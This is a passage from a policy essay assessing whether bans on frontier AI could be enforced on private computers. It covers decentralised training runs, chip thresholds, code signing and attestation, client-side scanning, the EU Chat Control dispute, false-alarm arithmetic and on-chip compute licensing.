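If a very good gaming graphics card could sustain 10¹⁴ operations a second, it would need about 158,000 years to train Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre like Microsoft's in Atlanta could do about 3 × 10²⁰ useful operations a second, enough to finish the same training in less than three weeks.

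### Why many small machines are a poor substitute

If the job would take one card 158,000 years, about 580,000 cards could in theory do it in 100 days. Gamers own far more than that. But the cards would all have to work on the same model, and they would run into two problems.

One obstacle is memory. While it trains a model, a computer has to store the weights, the latest corrections to them and some running averages, which together usually take about 16 bytes per weight. DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion weights, would need almost 11,000 gigabytes. The best gaming cards have about 32 gigabytes each, so it would take more than 300 of them just to hold one copy.

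The other is communication. In the simplest method, each machine trains its own copy of the model on different examples, and the machines average their corrections after every step. Epoch AI calculates that a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second would take about eight days to exchange one set of corrections for a model the size of DeepSeek v3. Training requires around 235,000 such exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years. Neighbouring chips in a data centre exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, tens of thousands of times faster than the home connection.

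Researchers have found ways to send much less data. Each machine can take many training steps before it exchanges data with the others. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, machines took up to 500 steps between exchanges, and the model was only slightly worse.

The machines can also reduce the data they exchange by sending only the largest corrections. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant sent 64 of every 4,096 values and saved the rest to add to later rounds. Each value took 14 bits, including 12 for its position, instead of the usual 32. This reduced the data by a factor of 64 × 32/14, or about 146. Participants also took 30 training steps between exchanges, so they sent over 4,000 times less data than if they had sent every value at 32 bits after every step.

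These savings make training less efficient. Epoch AI reports that using eight groups of machines instead of one, with many steps between exchanges, harmed the model as much as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computation as a data centre to produce an equally good model.

In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) avoided the memory problem by dividing a model's layers into seven stages, so that each participant's machine held only one. Each batch of text passed through one machine per stage, and the corrections came back the same way. The researchers compressed these signals about a hundredfold. Machines on the same stage averaged a small part of their weights in the background, so no machine had to wait.

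### The largest runs over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two activities that are both called "decentralised training". A large company can link several of its own data centres, or volunteers can pool their machines over the internet. The first is no evidence for Premise 1, since inspectors can visit several data centres almost as easily as one. The second is more relevant, although most volunteer runs have used data-centre chips.

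| Run | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Share of 5 × 10²⁶ | Main hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 0.01% | up to 112 H100s |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 0.1% | at least eight B200s per participant |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.005% | mostly consumer graphics cards |

The B200 is a newer Nvidia data-centre chip than the H100. The Covenant-72B training run was open to anyone, but in practice joining required a small server full of expensive AI chips. The resulting model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6% for a 2023 Meta model of similar size.

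Only Pluralis-8B, the model that Avraham and colleagues trained, comes close to the situation Togelius has in mind. Over 40 days, 330 contributors' machines took part, joining and leaving hundreds of times. The run used its chips 63% as efficiently as a comparable run on H100s in one place. But the whole network did only about as much useful work as 88 cards each performing 10¹⁴ operations a second, and at that rate it would have needed around 1,800 years to train Grok 4.

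Astral Codex Ten wrote in defence of Plan A that the largest decentralised training run had reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and that even this run used AI chips. The post doesn't give a source for the figure, but it matches the thousandfold gap that Epoch AI reported in December 2025 and the arithmetic for Covenant-72B. The comparison with Grok 4 probably makes decentralised training look closer to the frontier than it now is. Epoch AI found that computation for frontier models had recently grown about fivefold a year. If it kept growing at that rate for a year after Grok 4, Covenant-72B used only about 0.02% as much computation as a frontier model of July 2026.

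Decentralised runs have grown faster still, by about 20 times a year since 2020. Epoch AI calculates that they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued, but it doubts that volunteers can find enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project to date, folding@home, which simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, 100 days would give about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, comparable to GPT-4's training run but only 4% of Grok 4's. From this and the money invested in Bitcoin machines, Epoch AI estimates that decentralised runs could grow another 50 to 5,000 times, which it expects to take three to six years. But at 20 times a year, even 5,000-fold growth would take less than three years, so growth at that rate may end within three years.

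Officials could also stop today's volunteer training runs without entering anyone's home, by shutting down company-run services they depend on. Pluralis, the company behind Pluralis-8B, hosted the services that admitted new machines and saved copies of the model. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their corrections through storage rented from Cloudflare. A secret network could try to manage without such services, but it would still have to recruit enough strangers with good hardware while hiding from the police.

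### The 5–10% estimate

According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that somebody would have to link 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world to train one frontier model. The post concludes that even the Chinese government could not do this secretly.

A rough check suggests that the estimate is reasonable. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) put the combined capacity of the world's graphics processors and Google's AI chips at about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, probably at maximum speed. Machines working over the internet don't reach that speed. Avraham and colleagues' figures imply that about 22% of their network's computing power went into useful training. At that efficiency, 5–10% of the 2023 total would do roughly 4–8 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, and training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶. The match is partly luck, since the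 2023 total includes data-centre chips and is three years old.

The percentage overstates the difficulty for an organiser who picks fast machines, because it averages over machines of very different speeds. Most phones are far slower than a gaming card. If slow connections reduced each good card to a tenth of its speed, the organiser would need about 6 million cards, equal to well under 1% of the world's phones and computers. The organiser would still have to recruit 6 million gamers into a conspiracy, or hijack their cards and run them at full power for three months without many owners noticing.

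The share of the world's consumer computing power needed to train a model will also change. Astral Codex Ten projects that this computing power will double by the mid-2030s at current rates, or sooner if AI causes an economic boom. Plan A calls for considering limits on consumer hardware around the time it doubles. If frontier models keep growing fivefold a year, the share needed to train a new one will rise steeply. But the share needed to reproduce a model as capable as Grok 4 will fall, because chips and training methods are improving.

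### How long the gap could last

Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, argues that rules based on large data centres may stop working as models become smaller and cheaper to train. He cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard halves every 8.4 months. That is a fall by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a wide uncertainty range of about 1.9 to 4.8. Chips are improving too. According to Astral Codex Ten, the price of a given amount of computing power falls 30% a year, so the same money buys about 1.4 times as much each year. Together these rates are close to a projection by CNAS, a Washington think tank, that the cost of training to a fixed standard would fall about a thousandfold in five years.

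These rates show how long it might take before one card could train a model as good as Grok 4 within a year. The time has to fall by a factor of 158,000. If hardware improves 1.4 times a year and methods improve a times a year, the wait in years is

ln(158,000) / ln(1.4 × a)

With a = 3, slightly above the estimate Kembery cites, the wait is about eight years. The table also includes a = 6 and a = 16, in case progress is faster or AI systems begin to speed it up.

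| Yearly improvement in methods | One card | 1,000 cards | One card, if chips stop improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 years | 15 years | never |
| 3 times | 8.3 years | 3.5 years | 10.9 years |
| 6 times | 5.6 years | 2.4 years | 6.7 years |
| 16 times | 3.9 years | 1.6 years | 4.3 years |

The calculation ignores memory, so the card might be fast enough but unable to hold the model. It also leaves out failed attempts and the work of gathering good data. The column for 1,000 cards assumes that they lose no time communicating. The whole calculation assumes that every improvement in methods works equally well on a small machine, though some may help only when the model is very large.

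Amateurs may not keep up with the best methods either. Covenant-72B used more than half as many operations as the 2023 Meta model it roughly matched. With efficiency improving threefold a year, progress between 2023 and 2026 should have cut the number needed by a factor of more than ten. This is only one loose comparison, since Lidin and colleagues warn that the two models differ in data and training recipes. But it suggests that the best laboratories' efficiency doesn't automatically spread to everyone else.

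A sudden breakthrough could make the table far too optimistic for regulators. In the discussion of Zvi Mowshowitz's post on Plan A, one commenter replied that new designs that need far less computing power than frontier systems have been rare. That is a reasonable basis for a forecast over a few years, but it isn't very reassuring if a single breakthrough would be a disaster.

The table is about matching a fixed model. By the time somebody could train another Grok 4 at home, large companies would probably have much stronger systems, some of which could help defend against it. Whether that would be enough depends on the threat. A better AI might repair software before a home-made one could attack it, but it couldn't so easily protect people from a new biological virus.

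### Running and adapting a published model

Somebody who downloads an open-weight model can skip the 158,000 years. Running the model mainly takes enough memory to hold the weights. Software can store each weight in four bits, or half a byte, with some loss of quality, so a model with 32 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming card. A card that reads 1,000 gigabytes a second from its memory can go through all the weights about 60 times a second and produce up to 60 tokens in that time, which is faster than most people read.

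Larger models are harder to run at home. Covenant-72B would need 36 gigabytes of memory, or two good graphics cards. DeepSeek v3 would need about 336 gigabytes, which requires a server or an unusually expensive workstation. But small models have improved. Kembery noted in 2024 that Microsoft's Phi models matched or beat some rivals with about twice as many weights.

Open-weight models don't seem to be far behind the best closed ones. Astral Codex Ten predicted in mid-2026 that, if trends held, they would match Claude Fable and Mythos, two of Anthropic's most capable models, within 6–12 months. The U.S. government had temporarily banned Fable for fear that people would use it for hacking and terrorism, and let Anthropic release it again only with extra safeguards. Anthropic had not released Mythos to the public. A company can refuse dangerous requests to a model on its own servers, but nobody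 can enforce those refusals on a downloaded copy.

The 6–12 month forecast is an extrapolation about the best open-weight models, which tend to be too large for a gaming graphics card. A model that fits on one card would probably take longer to catch up. A home user can also run only a few copies at a time, whereas a data centre can run many thousands. The limit on copies matters a lot to someone who wants to replace a research laboratory, though little to someone who wants instructions for a weapon.

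A privately owned machine can also adapt an existing model. Training an 8.6-billion-weight model further on 10 million tokens of the owner's text would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, or roughly an hour and a half on the card in the example. Common shortcuts leave the original weights unchanged and train a small number of extra ones, so the card needs much less memory. Larger changes take longer. Lidin and colleagues used 14.8 billion tokens to turn Covenant-72B into a chat model, which would take the same card two years, if it had enough memory.

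Reinforcement learning, a kind of further training, works unusually well over the internet. A model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts takes most of the chips' time, and separate machines can do it without communicating with each other. According to Epoch AI, the INTELLECT-2 project used more than 800 machines in this way to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights. The more of a model's ability comes from this stage, the less the slow connections between homes will help enforce a limit on training.

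Premise 1 is therefore much stronger for running and adapting models than for training them. But people can run at home only models that somebody has published or stolen. The supply depends on a few developers, most of them Chinese companies. A government could stop new releases by regulating those companies, as Plan A would, but it could not recall the models people already have. A person who can download an equally good model has little reason to spend a year training one, so home training would matter more if new releases stopped.

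### Whether AI chips and ordinary chips can be told apart

Supporters of chip controls assume that officials can restrict AI chips and leave other hardware alone. The industry already makes a similar distinction. Epoch AI, which tracks sales of AI chips, notes that Nvidia reports data-centre revenue separately from gaming, and that data centres have brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue since 2024. Data-centre chips also have more memory and much faster connections to one another, which home machines lack for training large models.

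Critics of Plan A reply that all of these chips multiply matrices. Drawing pictures in games, editing video and running scientific simulations all take a lot of matrix multiplication, so a chip that could not do it would be useless for much besides AI. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, partly supports this view. It reports that some gaming cards are suitable for heavy AI work and could partly replace data-centre chips, yet are largely exempt from American export controls.

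The law can still distinguish between chips by performance. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, counts only chips above a threshold of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800, which the U.S. government has used as a threshold in its export rules. Those rules covered Nvidia's best gaming card in 2023, and the company soon released a slightly slower version for China.

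That episode supports both sides. Officials could tell which cards were over the threshold without looking inside anyone's computer. But the manufacturer made a card just below the threshold, and buyers could make up for the lost speed with a few more cards. Critics expect regulators to respond by lowering the threshold repeatedly until it covers ordinary computers. A rule that also covered memory and the speed of connections between chips would be harder to get around, because cutting those would weaken a chip more for large-scale training than for games.

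A fixed threshold will eventually cover ordinary gaming cards if they keep getting faster. Legislators could raise it every year to spare gamers, but this would gradually legalise hardware able to train today's frontier models. A rising threshold would protect the public only if the danger came from having more capable AI than everyone else, and not from AI reaching a certain level of ability.

### Slowing the progress itself

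Some supporters of strict limits accept that the gap will close if nobody intervenes, and propose slowing the progress that closes it. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes this position. It defends a ban on owning more than about eight unmonitored H100 chips, and notes that nine would cost at least $270,000. It adds that AI won't require enormous computing power forever, and also calls for a ban on research.

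A limit on chips would not be enough by itself. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, eight of them would need almost 5,000 years to train Grok 4. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and training methods by a factor of three, then after about six years, eight of the latest chips could do it in a year. A limit defined in terms of 2024 chips would remove the gains from hardware but not those from better methods.

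The earlier table shows the same for a single card. If chips stopped improving now and methods kept improving threefold a year, the wait would grow only from 8.3 to 10.9 years, but it would grow to 36 years if only methods stopped improving. Unfortunately, regulators can control chips more easily than methods. Few companies can make advanced chips, and their factories cost billions of dollars, whereas a researcher can invent a training method on paper and test it on a small model at home.

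Defenders of a research ban think most progress depends on industrial investment and large experiments, so governments could slow it a great deal by regulating companies and research institutes. If the defenders are wrong, the ban would have to cover private research and publication. A law against publishing better training methods might not require searching laptops, but it would restrict what scientists may write, and someone working alone who found a method that needs much less computing power could still use it in secret or post it online.

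## Locks, remote commands and scanning inside private machines

Once a dangerous model is on somebody's own computer, a ban on using it can work only if it is enforced on that computer. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that removing the safeguards from a published model often takes very little computing power. According to Premise 2, the government would have to monitor or control the machine itself. In 2011, the writer Cory Doctorow made the stronger argument that forbidding even one program requires someone to supervise all of them without the owner's knowledge.

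### Doctorow's argument

In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk to a hackers' conference, Doctorow (2011) argues that a computer is more like a wheel than a car. A legislature can ban hands-free phones from cars, because a car without one is still a car. Bank robbers rely on wheels to get away, but nobody would ask a legislature to do something about wheels, because nobody knows how to make one that works only for honest people. Doctorow thinks legislators treat computers like cars and see each program as a feature that the manufacturer could leave out.

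His argument has five steps.

1. A general-purpose computer runs any program its owner gives it.
2. Nobody knows how to build one that runs every program except a forbidden one.
3. A manufacturer who must block a program therefore has to add a supervisor, meaning software that checks what the machine is running and can stop it.
4. Some owners will want to remove the supervisor, so the manufacturer has to hide it or lock it against them.
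5. A ban on one program therefore puts every program on the machine under hidden supervision.

Doctorow's best example is 6 million music CDs from Sony. When a customer put one in a computer, it secretly installed software that detected and blocked attempts to copy the songs. The software altered the operating system so that the owner could not see it running. Sony recalled the discs in 2005, after a security researcher exposed them.

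The second step has some mathematical support. In the 1950s Henry Rice proved that no program can examine every other program and always tell correctly whether it will behave in a particular way. But a supervisor can get around this result by blocking every program it doesn't recognise, as game consoles do. The forbidden program then can't get through under a new name, though the supervisor also blocks many lawful programs, including anything the owner writes.

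Even a list of approved programs leaves a gap, because some approved programs can run unapproved code. A web browser runs code from almost any page, and a patient person could train a small model in a spreadsheet. To close this gap, the authorities would have to restrict programming tools and the many ordinary programs that contain them.

The second step is false for programs that need enormous resources. A home computer is far too slow to train a frontier model, so it needs no supervisor to stop it. Doctorow's argument therefore applies mainly to running and adapting published models.

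It also doesn't follow that the supervision must be hidden. iPhone buyers know that Apple decides which programs the phone will accept. The maker needs a lock that the owner can't remove, but it can announce the lock and design it to report nothing to anyone. Doctorow could reply that an owner who can't inspect the lock has to trust the maker about that. Still, without the word "hidden", the conclusion is that somebody other than the owner has to control the machine, which is enough for Premise 2.

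Doctorow accepts that some programs may do harm. He mentions modified self-driving cars and machines that assemble organisms, and expects some programs to frighten even him, but he thinks bans won't work. In the 1990s, he says, companies that sold locked music and films had to stop customers from saving unlocked copies, then from sharing them, then from finding the keys, and then from telling others how to find the keys. A 1996 copyright treaty led to laws against most of this, but copying kept getting easier. Singularity Weblog's *Copyright Was Just The Beginning* quotes his conclusion that we should look for ways to reduce the harm computers do "without recourse to spyware".

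The failure of copyright locks is stronger evidence against perfect enforcement than against ordinary enforcement. Zittrain agrees that most such locks failed, because skilled users broke them or customers refused to buy them. But he also observes that most people would rather slow down for a speed bump than invent a way around it. A lock that some users can break may therefore protect a record company's income quite well, though it would not satisfy Premise 4.

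### Code signing and trusted computing

Code signing is the usual way to make a machine refuse unapproved software. The approving authority reduces a program to a hash, a short number that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the program. It then uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. The machine holds a matching public key, which it can use to check signatures but not to make them.

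Here is how this works with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the secret key is 7, and the program's hash is 4. The authority raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, the machine raises 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash, so the program runs. If somebody changes the program and its hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4, so the two no longer match. Real keys have hundreds of digits, so nobody can work out the secret key from the public one.

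When such a machine starts, a small program built into the chip checks the software that loads the operating system. That software checks the operating system, which then checks each application. The machine can do this without an internet connection, so the authority learns nothing about the owner but still decides what the owner can run.

Much therefore depends on who controls the keys. On most PCs the owner can switch off the start-up check or add a key, so the check mainly protects the owner from viruses. On a games console only the manufacturer can approve software. Doctorow reports that human rights activists fear that repressive governments would approve only operating systems with secret surveillance built in. A lock can thus force people to use software that reports on them, even if the lock itself reports nothing.

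Trusted computing lets the owner run any program but prevents the machine from lying about it. A security chip keeps a record of what has started. Each time a program loads, the chip combines the old record with the program's hash and hashes the result:

new record = hash(old record, hash of program)

Since every record depends on all the earlier ones, software can't quietly remove itself from the history. The chip signs the record with a secret key and sends it to any service that asks for it, a procedure called remote attestation. The service can then check which software the machine started and refuse to deal with that machine.

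A bank might use attestation to turn away phones with tampered software. A government could require internet providers to turn away every computer without an approved operating system, though the owner could still run an open-weight model offline. Doctorow describes a better reason for control, which is that new software can make a baby monitor's radio interfere with air traffic control. The American telecoms regulator asked for comments on whether such radios should be inside trusted computing machines. Officials can detect a dangerous radio from outside the house because it is dangerous only when it transmits, but someone who runs an AI model in private needn't transmit anything.

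### Commands to machines already in homes

A tethered device regularly checks its maker's server for new software, verifies the software's signature, and installs it. The owner usually benefits, because the maker can fix security flaws overnight. But a court or government can also order the maker to send an update the owner doesn't want.

In 2004 the video recorder company TiVo sued EchoStar, a satellite television distributor, for infringing its patents. Zittrain reports that a Texas jury found for TiVo, which won $90 million in damages and interest. In August 2006 the court ordered EchoStar to disable recording and playback within 30 days in all but 192,708 of the millions of infringing machines already in customers' homes. Courts had long let officials seize pirated goods from warehouses, but nobody went from house to house to take them from buyers. EchoStar could do the equivalent with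 one update on its server.

The recorders kept working, because a higher court suspended the order while EchoStar appealed and the companies then settled in 2011. EchoStar and its sister company Dish agreed to pay TiVo $500 million. Zittrain mentions a 2001 case that went further in one respect, because the court ordered the internet provider AOL to stop its customers from completing an online session until an update had removed a disputed music player from their copies of AOL's software.

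The orders came out of ordinary disputes between companies. Neither court was trying to spy on anyone or to punish the customers, who had done nothing wrong. The cases suggest that remote control can be used without a tyrant, though the TiVo case also shows that appeals can stop an order before it takes effect.

The same connection can carry information out of the machine. *The Future of the Internet* (Zittrain, 2008) describes police officers who used secret warrants to listen to people in their cars through travel assistance systems. These systems had a microphone and a phone line so that drivers could call for help, and the operator could open the line remotely to trace a stolen car. The FBI obtained court orders that made one operator open the line so agents could listen.

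The operator challenged the orders, and a federal appeals court ruled in its favour in 2003 because the driver couldn't use the emergency service while the FBI was listening. American wiretap law requires companies to help only if this causes little interference with their service. The judges didn't decide that the practice invaded privacy too much, so an engineer could overcome their objection by designing a system that did both at once. One reader of Zittrain's essay replied that the orders weren't unusual, since police always keep a wiretap warrant secret from the suspect. That is a fair point about the law, but a traditional wiretap could pick up only what people said on the phone.

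Doctorow's example of a school district near Philadelphia involved no warrant. The district gave students laptops with software that let staff take pictures remotely through the camera, mainly to recover stolen machines. It photographed students thousands of times, including some while they were asleep or undressed at home. The district later settled with two of the students for $610,000.

### Scanning before encryption

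Many messaging apps use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender's and recipient's devices decrypt a message. The company that carries it sees scrambled data. Client-side scanning gets around this by checking the message on the sender's phone before encryption or on the recipient's phone after decryption.

The simplest kind of scanning looks for pictures that the authorities already know about. An organisation that holds illegal pictures calculates a fingerprint of each one, and the company puts the list of fingerprints on every phone. When somebody sends a picture, the phone calculates its fingerprint, and if it matches one on the list, the phone blocks the picture or reports it. Ordinary hashes would be easy to defeat, since changing one pixel changes the whole hash. Scanners for pictures therefore usually use fingerprints that stay similar when somebody crops or resizes the image,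 so two different pictures will occasionally match.

The other kind uses a classifier, an AI model that estimates whether a picture or conversation is illegal. It can find new material that isn't on any list, but it makes more mistakes.

Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, accept that in principle little or nothing leaves the phone unless the scanner finds a match. But they argue that scanners can fail, people can evade them, and governments can abuse them. A phone holds a person's notes, private messages and family photographs, and the scanner has to look at much of this to find a match. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* says it is completely false that client-side scanning works like spyware and gives adversaries easy access to a device. It also notes that Apple already detects sensitive photos on the device.

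The Centre is right that a program which compares digital fingerprints doesn't let a stranger browse the phone. But the Apple feature the Centre mentions warns a child about nudity, whereas a scanner for police use reports the phone's owner to somebody else. The owner also has to worry about who can change the list of fingerprints that the scanner checks against.

A scanner could look for the files of a known open-weight AI model in much the same way. It would have trouble with altered copies, because adapting a model changes its weights. It would need a classifier to recognise a new model that somebody had trained at home, and lawful and unlawful training could look identical.

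### The European Union's dispute

European legislators have argued over scanning since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that opponents call "Chat Control". Mondaq's *Chat Control* explains that the proposal would have let a national authority ask a court or an independent body to order a messaging service, even an encrypted one, to scan its users' messages. An order to look for abuse images could have lasted up to two years. The European Parliament excluded encrypted messages from its version in November 2023. In October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the negotiations among member states, gave up on a compromise and proposed dropping the compulsory orders.

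Companies had meanwhile scanned unencrypted messages voluntarily under a temporary exemption from EU privacy law. The exemption expired on 3 April 2026 because the two sides couldn't agree on an extension. On 9 July members of Parliament voted 314 to 276 in favour of rejecting a replacement, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*, but rejection at that stage required a majority of all members. Parliament then amended the replacement to exclude messages "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied".

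The words "will be" matter because client-side scanning checks a message on the phone before it is encrypted. Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* explains that the amendment rules out such scanning, which the expired exemption had allowed. The member states accepted the amendment on 23 July, with Hungary voting against and Belgium abstaining. France voted in favour but complained, in a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026), that the exclusion was very broad.

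The new exemption lasts until 3 April 2028. Google, Meta and Microsoft are among the companies that scan under it. The exemption's text, in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026), acknowledges that even voluntary scanning interferes with every user's privacy. It also says that the technology should intrude as little as possible and minimize false alarms.

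The permanent law was still undecided in early December 2026. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages. At least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for known images, new images and adults grooming children. Parliament wanted searches only for known images, and only of particular users whom the authorities had approved as targets in advance.

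A document leaked on 1 December. According to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, Ireland, then chairing the member states' negotiations, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could let companies scan on the device. More than 600 scientists from 34 countries signed a letter against it. The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the negotiators planned to finish on 8 December, but it was uncertain whether they would.

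After more than four years, the EU has not required anyone to scan encrypted messages, even for a crime that almost everyone abhors. This is some evidence that democracies can resist such proposals, but weaker evidence that they will keep resisting, because the leaked proposal came less than five months after Parliament voted for the protection.

### One billion machines and 1,000 violators

False alarms are a large part of the scientists' case. In an earlier letter, from 2025, more than 500 of them warned of "unacceptably high false positive and false negative rates" if governments scanned hundreds of millions of users (quoted in TechRadar's *It's just smoke and mirrors*). When violations are rare, even a very accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms.

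Suppose a government puts scanning software on one billion machines, and 1,000 of their owners are breaking the rule. The software detects 99% of violators and raises a false alarm on one innocent machine in 10,000. It flags 990 violators and about 100,000 innocent owners, so about one flagged owner in a hundred is guilty.

In general, if N is the number of machines, V the number of violators, d the detection rate and f the rate of false alarms, then

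share of flagged owners who are guilty = dV / (dV + f(N − V))

Detecting every violator would hardly help, because false alarms would still outnumber violators by a hundred to one. Reducing false alarms would help much more. With one false alarm per million machines, about half of the flagged owners would be guilty, and with one per 100 million, about 99% would be.

The example is also based on one check per machine. If the software checks every month and each check has an independent one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, it will wrongly flag about 1.2 million owners in a year.

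The government would have the resources to investigate the original 100,000 false alarms. At ten hours each, they would take a million hours, or about a year's work for 600 people. But officials would harm liberty by examining the private computers of 100,000 innocent people. How much this matters depends on what an examination involves. In the EU, a person has to confirm a suspected abuse image before the company sends it to the authorities, and this check may take only a few seconds. Someone investigating an unexplained training run might have to read the owner's programs and data to find out what the model was for.

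A second test that was as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes would remove most of the false alarms, leaving about 980 violators and only ten innocent owners flagged. But two tests often make the same mistakes. For example, a scientist's unusual but lawful program might look suspicious to both.

The second test would also let more violators go, and together the tests would miss about 20 of the 1,000. For most crimes, catching 98% of offenders would be an extraordinary success. But if each of those 20 had a system that could cause a catastrophe, the scheme would fail under Premise 4. A more sensitive test would miss fewer violators, but it would usually flag more innocent people.

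### Checks inside the chip

Software is fairly easy to replace, so some supporters of AI regulation would put the check in the chip. The U.S. government tried something similar for telephones in 1993, when it announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls but gave the police a way to listen.

Every Clipper chip had its own secret key. The government kept a copy split into two parts, each held by a different agency and useless without the other. During a call, the chip also sent the key to that call, encrypted so that only someone with the chip's secret key could read it. If the police had legal authority to listen, each agency would give them its part. Until then, the government would learn nothing about the conversation.

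The receiving Clipper chip was supposed to reject fake blocks, but its check had only 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T who later co-wrote *Bugs in our Pockets*, showed that a caller could find a fake that passed and so use the encryption without giving police access. Clipper phones were voluntary and competed with encryption that gave police no access. Few people bought them, and the government had given up on the chip by 1996.

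Current proposals are mostly for AI chips in data centres, but a government could require similar checks in consumer hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and rates how close each is to working. In one, thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip each keep an allowance of computation. The allowance shrinks as the chip works, and when it runs out the chip stops until it receives a new signed licence. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

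The operator of such a scheme might learn only how much computation each owner had used, but it could stop any chip by refusing to renew its licence. If all chips in a country worked this way, a government could shut down a newspaper's computers as easily as an illegal laboratory's. A thief with the signing key might be able to grant licences to anyone. Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, cited the Clipper chip as a warning in August 2025, after Chinese officials had questioned the company about possible back doors in its chips. He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers.

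Counting operations would also do little to prevent the forbidden uses of AI that are easiest at home. The gaming card in the earlier examples could adapt a small model in about an hour and a half. Someone who played demanding games for ten hours a week might use several times that much computation, so an allowance large enough for gamers would also permit the forbidden adaptation. A counter would be better at detecting a card that ran at full power for months as part of a large secret network.

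To catch smaller jobs, the chip would have to identify the kind of work it was doing. Ansari reports that classifiers have used signs such as power consumption and memory use to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Those tests took place on computer clusters whose operators cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against people who try to disguise their training.

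Even if nobody disguised what their machine was doing, 95% would be far too low for a billion homes. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of innocent machines, it would flag 50 million of them while finding 950 violators. It would recognise only that a machine was training something, which is usually lawful. Many games now run small AI models to sharpen their pictures, so ordinary play could also look suspicious.

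On-chip counters aren't ready either. Ansari cites estimates that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread enough. The total, five and a half to eight years, is close to the roughly eight years before one gaming card might be able to train a model as good as Grok 4. Even then, people would still have their old cards, and a government that wanted no gaps would have to find those cards or make them useless.

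### Checks that reveal only violations

The best reply to Doctorow is that a machine can check a rule without revealing what else its owner does. The best-known example is Apple's plan, announced in August 2021, to look for known images of child abuse among the photos that iPhone users uploaded to its online storage. Each phone would compare a photo's fingerprint with a scrambled list and attach the result in a form that neither the phone's owner nor Apple could read. Apple could open the results only after an account had about 30 matches. An employee would then look at low-quality copies of the matching pictures before reporting anyone.

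The threshold relied on school geometry. Suppose Apple needs a key to read the results, the key is 5, and the threshold is two matches. The phone secretly chooses a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 5, such as y = 5 + 3x. The first match gives Apple one point on the line, (1, 8). Lines through that point can cross the axis at any height, so Apple still knows nothing about the key. The second match gives Apple another point, (2, 11). Only one line passes through both points, so Apple can trace it back to the axis and find the key. For a threshold of 30, the phone uses a more complicated curve that takes 30 points to determine.

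A threshold also makes false alarms much rarer. If one innocent photo in a million matched by accident, about one in a hundred people with 10,000 photos would have a false match. Thirty independent false matches on the same account would practically never happen. Apple claimed it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year. The false matches might not be independent, though, since people take many similar pictures, and somebody could send an enemy harmless pictures that matched.

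Within weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted the fingerprinting program from iPhones and made pairs of different pictures with the same fingerprint. Privacy groups protested, and Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022 (Tsai 2025, *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*). Apple later explained that scanning for one type of content could lead to demands to scan for others. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection objects that it is speculation to claim that manipulation of the system was one reason for the withdrawal.

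A similar check for AI might use a zero-knowledge proof, which would let a chip prove it had stayed within a limit without revealing the program or data. Ansari finds that privacy-preserving checks are not yet good enough to enforce rules on AI. If they were, they would address much of the worry about surveillance, but owners would still have to trust several people.

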